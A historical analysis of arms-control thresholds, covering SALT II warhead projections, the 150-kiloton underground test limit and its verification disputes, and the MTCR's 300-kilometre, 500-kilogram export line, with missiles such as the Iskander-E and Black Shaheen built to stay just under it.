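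Kissinger's paper of December 1974 also projected warhead numbers. With the accord, he expected the United States to have about 11,000 by 1985 and the Soviet Union 8,000 or 9,000. Without it, he wrote, the Soviet total could be anywhere from 11,000 to 20,000. Reagan's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report* (1986) states that Soviet ballistic missiles carried about 5,000 warheads when the two countries signed SALT II and more than 9,000 by 1986. Bomber weapons would raise that total, but it would probably still be closer to Kissinger's projection with the accord than to most of his range without it.

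This appears to support Ford, but the high projections may have been wrong. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites a projection of 14,000 Soviet warheads on land-based missiles alone. The limits on MIRVed missiles and on warheads per missile probably held the total down somewhat, but they allowed thousands more warheads than the Soviet Union deployed, so they cannot account for the whole difference between the projection and the actual force.

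Reagan's letter of 5 August 1986 is the strongest official statement that the ceilings legitimized growth. He wrote that the SALT agreements had "codified a very major arms buildup", including a fourfold increase in Soviet strategic warheads and bombs since 1972. He added that without SALT II the Soviet Union "would not necessarily expand their forces significantly" beyond the increases the United States already expected under the treaty, because Soviet forces already exceeded the country's military needs.

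Together, these statements suggest that the treaty had little effect. If Soviet planners would have stopped at about the same level without it, the treaty did not restrain them, but there is also no sign that it made them build more. Codifying a buildup means writing down what the parties already intend to do, which is roughly what Kissinger had said about the American MIRV programme in 1974. Reagan also had a reason to make both claims, because he had just decided to abandon the limits and needed to show that they had failed and that dropping them would be safe.

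Reagan's opponents in Congress argued the opposite. Senator Dale Bumpers said that even the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several thousand more warheads by the mid-1990s without SALT than with it. Sam Nunn, a Democrat who usually supported the Pentagon, warned that Soviet factories could exploit the end of the limits sooner than American ones. Bumpers and Nunn were trying to save the treaty, so their estimates deserve the same caution as Reagan's. The two sides also disagreed partly because they had different periods in mind. Limits that had little effect on programmes already under way in 1979 might have mattered more for the weapons of the 1990s.

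There is some direct evidence for Ford's claim that, without an agreement, his own government would have sought a larger buildup. In August 1975, when the talks had stalled, Schlesinger sent Ford a list of measures to take if they failed. According to the OSD Historical Office, he wanted another $3 billion for defence in the 1977 budget, including $2 billion for strategic forces. The money would pay for two Trident submarines, faster production of B-1 bombers and more Minuteman III missiles than the 550 then planned. The extra $2 billion was about a ninth of what Ford had said the country was spending on strategic weapons. Congress might have refused the request.

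Ford's advisers had also promised that a cap would make reductions easier to negotiate. The only reduction in SALT II was from 2,400 to 2,250, about 6 per cent. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan proposed cutting strategic forces by half, and the next month he let the United States exceed the SALT limit with its 131st bomber. The two countries did not agree on large cuts until the 1991 START treaty, which limited warheads as well as delivery vehicles.

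## The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974, five months before the Vladivostok meeting. The treaty prohibited underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Each country could still test weapons about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the limit was about two and a half times the average yield of all underground tests. The treaty set no maximum number of tests, although both governments promised to keep the number to an unspecified minimum. The yield limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976.

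Nixon wanted an agreement to sign at the summit. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history of the negotiations, SALT II could not be ready in time, and the Watergate scandal gave him another reason to show that he still controlled foreign policy. A high threshold avoided both the old dispute about inspectors and the opposition of the military and the weapons laboratories to a complete ban. Brezhnev had proposed a complete ban, with a right to withdraw if other countries kept testing. Henry Kissinger expected France and China to keep testing and dismissed the offer as a manoeuvre against China.

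### How the leaders settled on 150

*The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, by Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, describes the five weeks of talks in Moscow before the summit. Soviet weapons officials had first wanted a sliding scale that would permit one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. The Americans wanted a single limit, probably between 100 and 200 kilotons. Near the end, their chief negotiator, Walter Stoessel, asked each member of the delegation for a number. The diplomats and arms controllers gave lower figures than the Pentagon's representatives. The two delegations then left a blank in the text for Nixon and Brezhnev to fill in.

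William Hyland, a former aide to Kissinger, gave one account of how the limit was chosen. In 1984 he told a senior Soviet negotiator at an embassy reception that the American military had wanted a threshold of 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this was too high, and he and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on 200. Kissinger later decided that 200 was still a bit too high, so Nixon proposed 150 in the Kremlin, and Brezhnev accepted while Gromyko was still holding out for 200. The negotiator wrote the story in his diary the next day. He had not been in the room and did not guarantee it, but he thought it fairly reliable.

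American records support only part of this. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* for 20 June show Kissinger telling Nixon, a week before the summit, that the United States had "set it for now at 150 kilotons". In the State Department's record of the Kremlin meeting, Kissinger says he proposed 150 to Gromyko that morning. Brezhnev accepts the figure and calls it "a big concession on our part". Nobody mentions 200. Kissinger and Gromyko may have discussed that number earlier in the year, but if so, the Americans had dropped it before Nixon arrived in Moscow.

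The military's request for 600 kilotons is harder to confirm. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) asked for a limit of seismic magnitude 5.8, a measure of how strongly an explosion shakes the ground. Defence Secretary Schlesinger told the June meeting that it mattered little to the United States whether the threshold was 75 or 150 kilotons, and that a lower one might even be better. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that people would see a high threshold as "no limit at all". Kissinger opposed a 500-kiloton limit because yield estimates could be wrong by a factor of one and a half to two, which would make the limit nearly meaningless.

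### Finishing the large tests first

By the early 1970s both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads, including those for multiple-warhead missiles. Large tests had also become unpopular. Explosions in Nevada shook buildings in Las Vegas, and in 1971 a test of almost five megatons in the Aleutian Islands caused a public uproar. Kissinger assured Nixon that the treaty would still permit "a vigorous U.S. underground testing program". Schlesinger thought that even a complete halt to testing would not severely damage the United States, because accuracy now mattered more than better explosives. Nixon compared the treaty to the 1972 agreements: "We agreed not to do things we were not going to do anyway."

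The delay before the limit took effect gave the laboratories time to complete their remaining large tests. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger (1974) passed on Nixon's order for a programme to finish all essential testing above 100 kilotons by 1 January 1976. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted until 1 July, by which time they could complete three warheads. The treaty's start date for the limit fell halfway between the two.

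At the June meeting, Admiral Moorer of the Joint Chiefs recalled that the Soviet Union had rushed to finish its atmospheric tests before the 1963 ban. Nixon suggested that the United States could speed up its own testing. "And we plan to do so," said Schlesinger, adding that the commission would concentrate on yields above the threshold. Colby, the intelligence director, had seen no sign of a similar Soviet effort.

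Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kilotons "during 1972-1976", before the limit took effect. Three of the Soviet explosions were between 1.5 and 10 megatons. His American total includes the Aleutian test of 1971, so it covers a slightly longer period than he gives. A Soviet negotiator gave figures of 18 Soviet and seven American tests for 1969 to 1973. These lower figures do not contradict Ifft's because they cover different years.

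Together, the two counts give a rough minimum for the 27 months from the start of 1974 to the deadline at the end of March 1976. Even if all seven American tests in the earlier count are among Ifft's 13, the other six must have taken place in that period. The same subtraction leaves at least six Soviet tests. The actual numbers were probably higher, since some tests in the earlier count took place before Ifft's period began. However, the earlier American figure came from press reports and may have missed some tests, and a few of the 1974 explosions may have preceded the signing.

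Nixon ordered the programme of large tests because a limit was coming, so the treaty probably encouraged testing, at least for a time. Without a treaty, the laboratories might have carried out most of the same tests over a longer period.

Ifft nevertheless calls the limit "a real constraint", and his figures support this. Each country conducted a little over 20 tests a year in the 1970s, and before the limit roughly one American test in seven and one Soviet test in four were above 150 kilotons. After March 1976 designers had to give up such tests or make them smaller.

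Kissinger expected the treaty to push Soviet designers towards smaller warheads. He saw this as an advantage because the Soviet Union would find it harder to use the greater carrying capacity of its missiles for more powerful explosives. Schlesinger pointed out that the United States was best at making small, efficient warheads, and that the treaty left the Soviet Union free to catch up.

### The treaty on peaceful explosions

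Both countries had also set off nuclear explosions for engineering. The Soviet Union used them to put out oil-well fires and survey deep rock, and was considering a canal that would divert northern rivers towards the Volga. A nuclear device for digging a canal is essentially the same as a weapon, so a government could have tested a large warhead and called the test a construction project.

According to the State Department, Kissinger warned Gromyko at the summit that the United States could not ratify the treaty without some assurance about peaceful explosions. Gromyko refused any arrangement that might deny the Soviet Union the right to conduct them. Shortly before the summit, Ifft, an American colleague and their Soviet counterpart had thought of covering peaceful explosions in a separate treaty. In September, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger that the American agencies largely agreed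 there should be no peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons. Many members of Congress regarded such explosions as a serious loophole.

President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed the second treaty on 28 May 1976. It applied the 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion but allowed groups of explosions totalling up to 1,500 kilotons, with foreign observers present to check the individual yields. The negotiators classified explosions by location to avoid having to judge their purpose. Any explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapon test, and one anywhere else counted as peaceful.

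The largest American peaceful explosion had been 105 kilotons and the largest Soviet ones about 140, so the new limit was higher than anything either programme had used. By then both governments had lost interest in very large projects, and Ifft writes that the treaty "was never really used". Still, the negotiators had removed the easiest way around the weapons limit and, unlike in 1963 and 1972, had done so before either government needed it.

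### Testing up to the limit

Ford cut back the safeguard on atmospheric testing in 1976 but continued the underground programme. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 319* (1976), dated 2 March, records that he approved a detailed schedule of underground tests for the months before and after the deadline.

According to *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987), the United States conducted about 20 tests a year from 1970 to 1985. At that rate, it would have conducted nearly 200 between the start of the limit and the end of 1985. The promise to keep tests to a minimum therefore seems to have had little effect.

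The yields of American tests from 1980 to 1984 fall mainly into two groups. Many were between 5 and 15 kilotons, and von Hippel and colleagues attribute this group mostly to tests of the smaller explosives that set off larger weapons. They attribute the second group, close to 150 kilotons, to the treaty. The National Academies likewise report that the laboratories wanted to test as close to the limit as possible.

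A cluster of tests near the limit might suggest that designers treated 150 kilotons as a target. But it would also appear if they had wanted to test a 400-kiloton weapon at full power and the treaty had forced them to reduce the yield.

Designers could not predict a yield exactly, so a test planned for 150 kilotons might exceed the limit. The Soviet Union had proposed allowing for this, and the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though they would be a cause for concern and either side could ask for consultations. This probably made it easier to plan tests right up to the limit, since designers did not have to leave a margin for error.

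The limit applied only to tests, so both countries could still keep and build warheads more powerful than 150 kilotons. One way was to use a design that had already passed a full-power test. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) complained that the United States had to rely on such older designs for its MX and Trident II missiles, and argued that even slight design changes could improve performance considerably.

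The other way was to test a new weapon below its full yield. Carson Mark, a former weapon designer, discussed this in a 1986 response to Taylor, in *Nuclear Testing Is a Pandora's Box*, which argued for a complete test ban. Mark wrote that experts' estimates of the highest full yield a test could support ranged from two to five times the test yield, and that about three times was a reasonable middle figure. At three times, a 150-kiloton test could support a new weapon of about 450 kilotons, or 750 at the highest estimate.

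The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the treaty, similarly argued that the limit prevented the development of new warheads with yields of more than a few hundred kilotons. It quoted two officials at the Livermore weapons laboratory, who said that progress in warhead design had levelled off because of the treaty, not because there was nothing left to invent. The laboratory wanted more freedom to test, so its officials had reason to exaggerate. But Mark wanted a far lower threshold, and his rule also implies that the treaty restricted new high-yield weapons.

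### Did the Soviet Union exceed 150 kilotons?

Kissinger had told Nixon that a high enough threshold would avoid serious verification problems. A large underground explosion is easy to detect, but monitors also had to determine whether it exceeded 150 kilotons. They estimated yield from the strength of the tremor, which also depends on the type of rock, its water content and the waves' route to distant instruments. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation described the uncertainty as a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could occasionally look like one of 75 or 300.

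The treaty provided for the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have helped them interpret the tremors from each other's tests. But the exchange was to happen only when they ratified the treaty. Ford did not want a Senate debate during his 1976 election campaign, and Jimmy Carter did not want to endanger the other arms treaties he hoped to get approved. Both governments promised to observe the limit in the meantime, so they followed it for more than 14 years without the data they had agreed were necessary to check it.

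Leaked accusations of Soviet cheating soon appeared in American newspapers. In 1977 the Carter administration began correcting its estimates of Soviet yields for differences between the Soviet and American test sites, which cut the estimates roughly in half. The Heritage Foundation accused the administration of adjusting the method to make the Soviet Union look compliant.

Its main evidence came from comparing tests at a single site in Kazakhstan. Tremors from the same place travel through the same rock, so analysts could compare them without knowing the exact yields. The explosions after 1978 appeared to be about twice as large as those of the previous two years. Either the later tests were around 300 kilotons and violated the limit, or the earlier ones were no more than about 75. The foundation found it implausible that the Soviet Union would have tested at half the permitted yield for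 almost three years.

Later findings make that less implausible. British seismologists had estimated lower Soviet yields because they allowed for the harder rock at the Soviet site. Ifft reports that experts eventually accepted the British figures as more accurate. He adds that it is still unknown whether the Soviet Union exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose, and unclear how often the United States did so by accident. If the British were right, Soviet tests may have stayed well below the limit in the treaty's first years.

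Ronald Reagan refused to seek ratification until the Soviet Union agreed to better verification. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, using a cable in a hole beside the nuclear device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it moved outward, and the wave's speed gave the yield. The two treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990 and gave each country the right to measure any explosion above 50 kilotons this way. Soviet observers monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. The Americans never monitored a Soviet test under the treaty, because the Soviet Union had already stopped testing.

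### Proposals for a lower threshold

Supporters of a complete ban objected in the 1970s that a threshold of 150 kilotons was so high that it was meaningless. They also feared that a threshold would be hard to remove once it was in a treaty. The Reagan administration gave them some reason for this fear. In February 1987 a spokesman said that keeping nuclear weapons safe and reliable required "some level of underground nuclear testing as permitted by existing treaties". Reagan had also told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the two countries should solve the verification problems of the 1974 and 1976 treaties before negotiating further limits.

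The threshold therefore helped the administration defend continued testing, but it probably did not cause the opposition to a complete ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that in March 1977 the chiefs advised against such a ban, partly because it might affect military capabilities. They had preferred underground testing to a complete ban since 1963, long before the threshold existed.

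Some members of Congress wanted a much lower limit. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and allowed monitoring stations on its territory. Congress dropped the provision from that year's final bill, but the House passed it again in May 1987.

That autumn von Hippel and colleagues proposed a limit of one kiloton, with an exception for about one test a year of between 5 and 15 kilotons. They based the exception on what the laboratories said they needed. Officials often defended testing as a way to keep old weapons reliable, but they attributed only eight tests between 1970 and 1985 to the need to correct defects in stockpiled weapons. Von Hippel and colleagues assumed that a similar number of additional tests were done to find out how serious suspected defects were, so about one of the 20 tests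 a year was for reliability. Almost all the known problems involved parts that designers could test at 15 kilotons or less.

Developing new weapons took far more testing. Even a modestly improved version of an existing warhead typically needed about ten tests before the military could deploy it. Under the proposal, one larger test a year would have let the laboratories keep checking old weapons at the same rate, which was the usual official reason for testing. But they would have made only slow progress on new weapons, the main use of testing.

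Other critics of testing thought even one kiloton was too much. Taylor, a former bomb designer, expected strong pressure to test just below any threshold, followed by new disputes about whether someone had crossed it. He also feared that designers would turn to small weapons with unusual effects, such as narrow beams of radiation for attacking satellites. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, wanted to allow only nuclear explosions small enough to set off safely inside an occupied building.

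Mark preferred a threshold because he thought governments should not ban tests they could not reliably detect. He suggested starting at three or five kilotons and lowering the limit as monitoring improved. By his rule of three, a limit of three kilotons would prevent new weapons much larger than about ten. Christopher Paine, one of von Hippel's co-authors, doubted that small tests would produce the weapons Taylor described. He recalled that Edward Teller had helped persuade Congress in 1958 that small tests would lead within seven years to "clean weapons" that would transform warfare. Taylor was raising the same possibility almost 30 years later.

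The United States and the Soviet Union never lowered the 150-kiloton limit before they stopped testing. The 1974 treaty remains in force, so its limit would apply if Washington or Moscow resumed underground tests.

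## Missiles built to stay under the 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram export line

In April 1987 the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), under which they would normally refuse to export any missile or drone that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The MTCR did not limit the missiles they built for their own forces. Like the cruiser rule of 1922, it restricted the size of each weapon but not the number, so a country could sell as many smaller missiles as it liked. Manufacturers have since listed several missiles with ranges of 280 or 290 kilometres.

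### A common policy without a treaty

The regime now has 35 members. The MTCR describes itself as "an informal political understanding" with no legally binding obligations, and it has no secretariat or inspectors. Each government applies the rules through its own export laws. The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* leave every decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement", although members promise to consult one another before selling something that another member has refused to sell. US law also penalizes some sales. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, Washington typically bars offenders from American government contracts, aid and arms purchases for two years.

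The rules divide exports into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their main subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" these exports regardless of the buyer's purpose, and approve them only rarely. They have also agreed not to export factories for making Category I items. Category II covers less sensitive components and materials, many with civilian uses. Governments judge these exports case by case.

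At first the regime was concerned only with nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological weapons, which can weigh much less than a nuclear bomb. According to Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, the members responded by putting all other complete missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or more into Category II, whatever their payload. They also extended the presumption of denial to any missile they judged a buyer would use for chemical or biological weapons. From 1993, therefore, a manufacturer could no longer avoid the controls on complete missiles by cutting the payload alone and had to bring the range below 300 kilometres.

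### Where the two numbers came from

The figures date from a Pentagon working group that met on 3 June 1983. Speier, a former Defense Department official who took part in the negotiations, explains how the group chose them in his 1995 history, *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. Tom Karako, a critic of the regime, reprints the passage in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute.

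A specialist at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear power was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group chose 500. It based the range on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. A commander there would want to keep launchers well back from the border and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 kilometres. The group also proposed a minimum accuracy of 10 kilometres, but the threshold for complete missiles is based only on payload and range.

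The 500-kilogram payload limit was slightly above the low end of the Livermore estimate, so a missile that could carry 480 kilograms would be outside Category I but might still carry the lightest of the weapons the specialist had in mind.

According to Karako, the Soviet Scud was the only widely distributed ballistic missile above the threshold in 1987. The seven founders did not sell Scuds, so the policy probably cost them little existing business. Russia, which had inherited the Soviet missile industry, joined in 1995.

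### Why payload and range are interchangeable

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and coasts the rest of the way. The same motor accelerates it to a higher speed if the warhead is lighter. Over short distances, range increases roughly with the square of that speed, so 10 per cent more speed gives about 21 per cent more range. A cruise missile's engine runs throughout the flight, so designers can extend its range by replacing some of the warhead with fuel. Its range also depends on altitude, because a jet usually burns less fuel per kilometre in thin air.

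A missile can fly farther with a lighter warhead, so a seller could advertise a short range with a heavy warhead for a missile capable of flying much farther with a light one. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) tells governments to take this trade-off into account. It defines range as the greatest distance the design allows when the missile is fully fuelled, regardless of operational restrictions or the reach of any data link. Its definition of payload includes fuzes, removable supports and decoys as well as explosives. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a guide to the controlled items, warns that a missile's inherent capability "may differ significantly from manufacturers specifications".

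Under these definitions, a manufacturer can shorten a missile's range by fitting a smaller motor or fuel tank, but not by selling the full-sized missile with software or a manual that limits it to 280 kilometres. This distinction matters equally for computer chips designed to stay under an export threshold.

Because the rules judge missiles by capability, Category I also includes rockets that nobody intends as weapons of attack, such as those that launch satellites. Karako complains that a strict reading of the rules blocked foreign sales of Israel's Arrow 3, which intercepts ballistic missiles, because a buyer could in principle turn its booster into an offensive weapon. The State Department eventually dropped its opposition, and Germany is buying the system.

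### The Iskander and other missiles just under 300 kilometres

Russia sells an export version of its Iskander ballistic missile, the Iskander-E. CSIS's *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)* gives it a range of 280 kilometres with a 480-kilogram payload. The Russian army's version has a range of 400 to 500 kilometres and carries 480 to 700 kilograms. The trade publication Army Technology's *Iskander Tactical Ballistic Missile System* states that the manufacturer designed the export model to meet the regime's guidelines.

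Other countries have missiles with similar ranges. The table uses estimates from the Arms Control Association's list of the world's ballistic missiles.

| Missile | Country | Estimated range | Country's relation to the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-11 | China | 280 km | Agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines; not a member |
| Iskander-E | Russia | 280 km | Member since 1995 |
| LORA | Israel | 280 km | Follows the guidelines; not a member |
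| Bora-1 | Turkey | 280 km | Member since 1997 |
| Hrim-2 (in development) | Ukraine | 280 km | Member since 1998 |
| Ghaznavi | Pakistan | 290 km | Not a member |

As with the American nuclear tests just below 150 kilotons, this cluster does not show whether designers stretched small missiles up to the limit or cut large ones down to it. Some of the missiles may have had nothing to do with exports. The Iskander is more informative because Russia also developed a longer-range version for itself. Russia first displayed the export model in 1999, while the missile was still in trials, and its army began using the system in 2006, so it apparently planned early on to keep the longer range for its own forces.

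Public sources do not reveal how the manufacturer shortened the export model's range, and they give the same length and diameter for both versions. *The Iskander-M and Iskander-K*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimates that the army's version can fly about 500 kilometres with a 700-kilogram warhead, and up to twice as far with a lighter warhead or a different trajectory. A smaller load of propellant would make the export model's reduction genuine, but if it had the same motor and only software limited its range, it would belong in Category I regardless of the range advertised.

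Even an Iskander whose range had really been shortened would need only 7 per cent more range, or about 3.5 per cent more speed, to reach 300 kilometres. A lighter warhead might provide that. The missile would then fall into Category II, where the Russian government would have to consider the sale but would not have to presume against it. Staying below both limits therefore gave the seller some protection if either figure was disputed.

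The army's version of the Iskander also seems to stay within a limit. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces had forced Moscow to give up the Oka, the missile the Iskander replaced. The treaty's ban started at 500 kilometres, exactly the figure usually given for the Iskander's maximum range. Judging by RUSI's estimate, the missile could fly well beyond that with a small warhead.

Armenia became the first buyer of the Iskander-E in 2016. Algeria bought 48 launchers the next year, as many as four Russian brigades then had. Buyers got a much shorter range than the Russian army. A 280-kilometre launcher can cover less than half the area that a 400-kilometre one can, and less than a third of the area that a 500-kilometre one can. Whether the shorter range protects a neighbour depends on distance. In a region as compact as Korea, where a range of 300 kilometres was supposed to matter,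 280 would be almost as dangerous.

Russia may also have made an exception for its ally Belarus, which the Arms Control Association lists as operating the army version, with a range of 400 kilometres. Russia is the only known maker of that version. The guidelines do not prevent such a transfer if the exporting government judges the occasion rare enough.

### The Black Shaheen sale

In the 1990s the United Arab Emirates wanted a long-range missile for its aircraft, and the French company Matra offered a version of its Apache. The aviation journalist Douglas Barrie reported concern among member governments that the sale would break the guidelines "at least in spirit".

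The Emirates bought the Black Shaheen, a modified version of the Anglo-French cruise missile that Britain calls Storm Shadow and France calls SCALP. Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles* puts the 1997 order at 600 missiles and gives the export version a range of 290 kilometres and a certified payload below 500 kilograms. It also reports that some sources give the standard missile a range of more than 560 kilometres. The payload is less certain, because CSIS's *SCALP EG / Storm Shadow / SCALP Naval / Black Shaheen* puts it at exactly 500 kilograms, which meets the Category I payload threshold. The sellers' case therefore depended on the range, which the United States suspected was more than 300 kilometres.

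At the time the regime had no definition of range. Speier told the Arms Control Association that some members had calculated a cruise missile's range at an inefficient altitude, according to its report *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*. A missile could therefore pass as under the limit even if it would fly more than 300 kilometres at a better altitude. In September 2002 the members agreed to calculate a cruise missile's range at its most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, explains that Washington had pushed for tighter rules to prevent more sales like that of the Black Shaheen.

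The Black Shaheen's range was probably both reduced and measured leniently. If the figures for the two versions are roughly comparable, the manufacturer must have cut the range considerably. But the American suspicion is also plausible, given how members had been measuring cruise missiles. The British government also had a say because it licensed parts. In January 1999 a minister told Parliament that Britain had not yet approved any, but expected to allow sub-assemblies to be sent to France once the parties had agreed on "suitable technical safeguards" (Hansard (1999)). He did not say whether these would limit the range or protect secret technology.

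GEC-Marconi, one of Matra's rivals, is a clearer example of a company designing a missile to stay under the limit. Britain had blocked it from offering the Emirates its PGM-4 missile because the range was close to 300 kilometres, according to FlightGlobal. The company redesigned the missile to reduce its range, and the government let it compete. If Matra was in the same competition, as seems likely, the Emirates chose the missile whose range the Americans disputed.

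The new definition did not stop such exports. In 2010 news leaked that Britain planned to sell Storm Shadow to Saudi Arabia. The plan drew no outcry like the one over the Emirates, though Arms Control Wonk had expected one.

### Range limits on home-built missiles

South Korea accepted limits on missiles it built for itself, through bilateral agreements with the United States. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Long Bow* (2012), the country had been trying to obtain longer-range missiles since at least 1975, before any of these agreements existed, and President Park Chung-hee's efforts failed in 1979. That year South Korea agreed to stay within 180 kilometres.

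| Year | Maximum range | South Korean missiles with matching ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | Hyonmu-1, 180 km |
| 2001 | 300 km | Hyonmu-2, 180–250 km |
| 2012 | 800 km | Hyunmoo-2B, 500–800 km; Hyunmoo-2C, 800 km |
| 2021 | No limit | |

*The ranges of the missiles are Arms Control Association estimates. CSIS dates the second step to 1997, not 2001.*

Spector counts the 2001 agreement among the regime's successes because it kept South Korean missiles below 300 kilometres. But the agreement also raised South Korea's previous limit by two-thirds. The Arms Control Association explains that Washington agreed to the increase to bring South Korea into the regime. The new limit was the range the Pentagon had chosen 18 years earlier as the shortest likely to interest military planners in Korea.

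The 2012 agreement allowed South Korea missiles with a range of 800 kilometres and a 500-kilogram payload, enough to reach all of North Korea. South Korea tested a 500-kilometre missile in June 2015 and soon announced plans to deploy an 800-kilometre one. Karako regards the gradual loosening of the limits as a practical necessity, since South Korea needed the missiles against North Korea. The agreements probably delayed longer-range missiles, and then gave official approval to each new generation. There is no sign that the agreements created South Korea's interest in missiles, which was older than the first limit.

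After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council imposed a limit on Iraq, prohibiting it from having missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. Iraq still developed the Al Fat'h, with an estimated range of 160 kilometres, and the Al Samoud II, with a range of 180 to 200. In 2003 UN inspectors determined that both missiles exceeded the limit, the Al Fat'h by perhaps ten kilometres, and on 1 March the inspectors began destroying them. By the time the inspectors left the country, they had destroyed about two-thirds of the Al Samoud IIs Iraq had declared, according to the Arms Control Association. No inspector has comparable powers over an exporter in the MTCR.

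### What the regime stopped, and what it left alone

The best argument for the regime is that many countries gave up missiles above the threshold. In 1990 Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended a joint ballistic missile project, the Condor II, and Taiwan abandoned a rocket that could have been used as both a satellite launcher and a weapon. Brazil ended two missile programmes in the early 1990s, and South Africa gave up a ballistic missile and a related space rocket in 1994. Several eastern European countries destroyed their Category I missiles, partly to improve their chances of joining the regime. Spector concludes that the regime and the norm it created have suppressed the spread of such missiles "to a remarkable degree".

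He concedes that almost all of these decisions also had other causes, including new governments, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the wish for closer ties with the West. He thinks the regime gave diplomats a standard to press for when such events created an opening. This modest claim is convincing. Even Karako, who wants the United States to relax the rules radically, credits them with slowing missile programmes and helping to reverse a few.

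The failures were mostly in countries outside the regime. Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and, before it joined, India all expanded their ballistic missile forces. Chinese firms continued to supply missile technology after Beijing promised in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 to halt missile exports. The threshold could not stop a determined government from developing its own missile, though it could make parts harder to buy.

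The regime also did not restrict the missiles of its most powerful members. The United States generally required new members without recognized nuclear status to give up Category I missiles, but it let Ukraine keep its Scuds in 1998. In 2016 the members admitted India without this condition, although India was already developing a missile with a range above 5,000 kilometres. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that joining may help a country legitimize its existing long-range missiles, and that this may have influenced India. India had developed its missiles before it joined, so membership could have helped to excuse them but did not cause India to build them.

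Karako argues that refusing to export drones and missiles encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own and helped China find customers. This would be a different kind of displacement from the growth in warheads under SALT I, because production moved to other countries rather than to other weapons. He points out that Ukraine was flying Turkish drones, not American ones, when Russia invaded in February 2022. But Turkey has belonged to the regime since 1997 and has accepted the same guidelines, which weakens the example. American officials may have applied them more strictly.

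### Drones and the weakening of the presumption

The regime has covered drones since 1987, and the American Predator and Reaper were subject to its strict Category I controls. In 2017, the United States began asking the other members to relax the rules for slower drones. Such a change requires consensus, which the members did not reach after three years of revised proposals.

On 24 July 2020 the first Trump administration therefore announced that it would treat selected Category I drones with top speeds below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. Ford, the State Department official in charge, defended this in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) as a responsible way to apply the presumption of denial. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that many people consider faster vehicles more effective for delivering nuclear,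 chemical or biological weapons. But supporters of looser rules also wanted to help American manufacturers compete with foreign ones. The government reclassified the drones by adding speed to the test, though they were no less capable than before.

President Joe Biden kept the policy. In January 2025 he also told agencies to be more flexible about exporting Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to certain partners with strong export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*. He still excluded complete factories.

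The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025) records that the department still called the regime an important part of national security policy.

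Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official who had long worked on the regime, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimize doing the same for conventionally armed missiles. Karako makes almost that argument in his paper. He welcomes the 2025 change but complains that it covers only drones, and he wants a presumption in favour of supplying long-range missiles to close allies. Washington has not adopted that position, but the exception for drones has made it easier to argue for.

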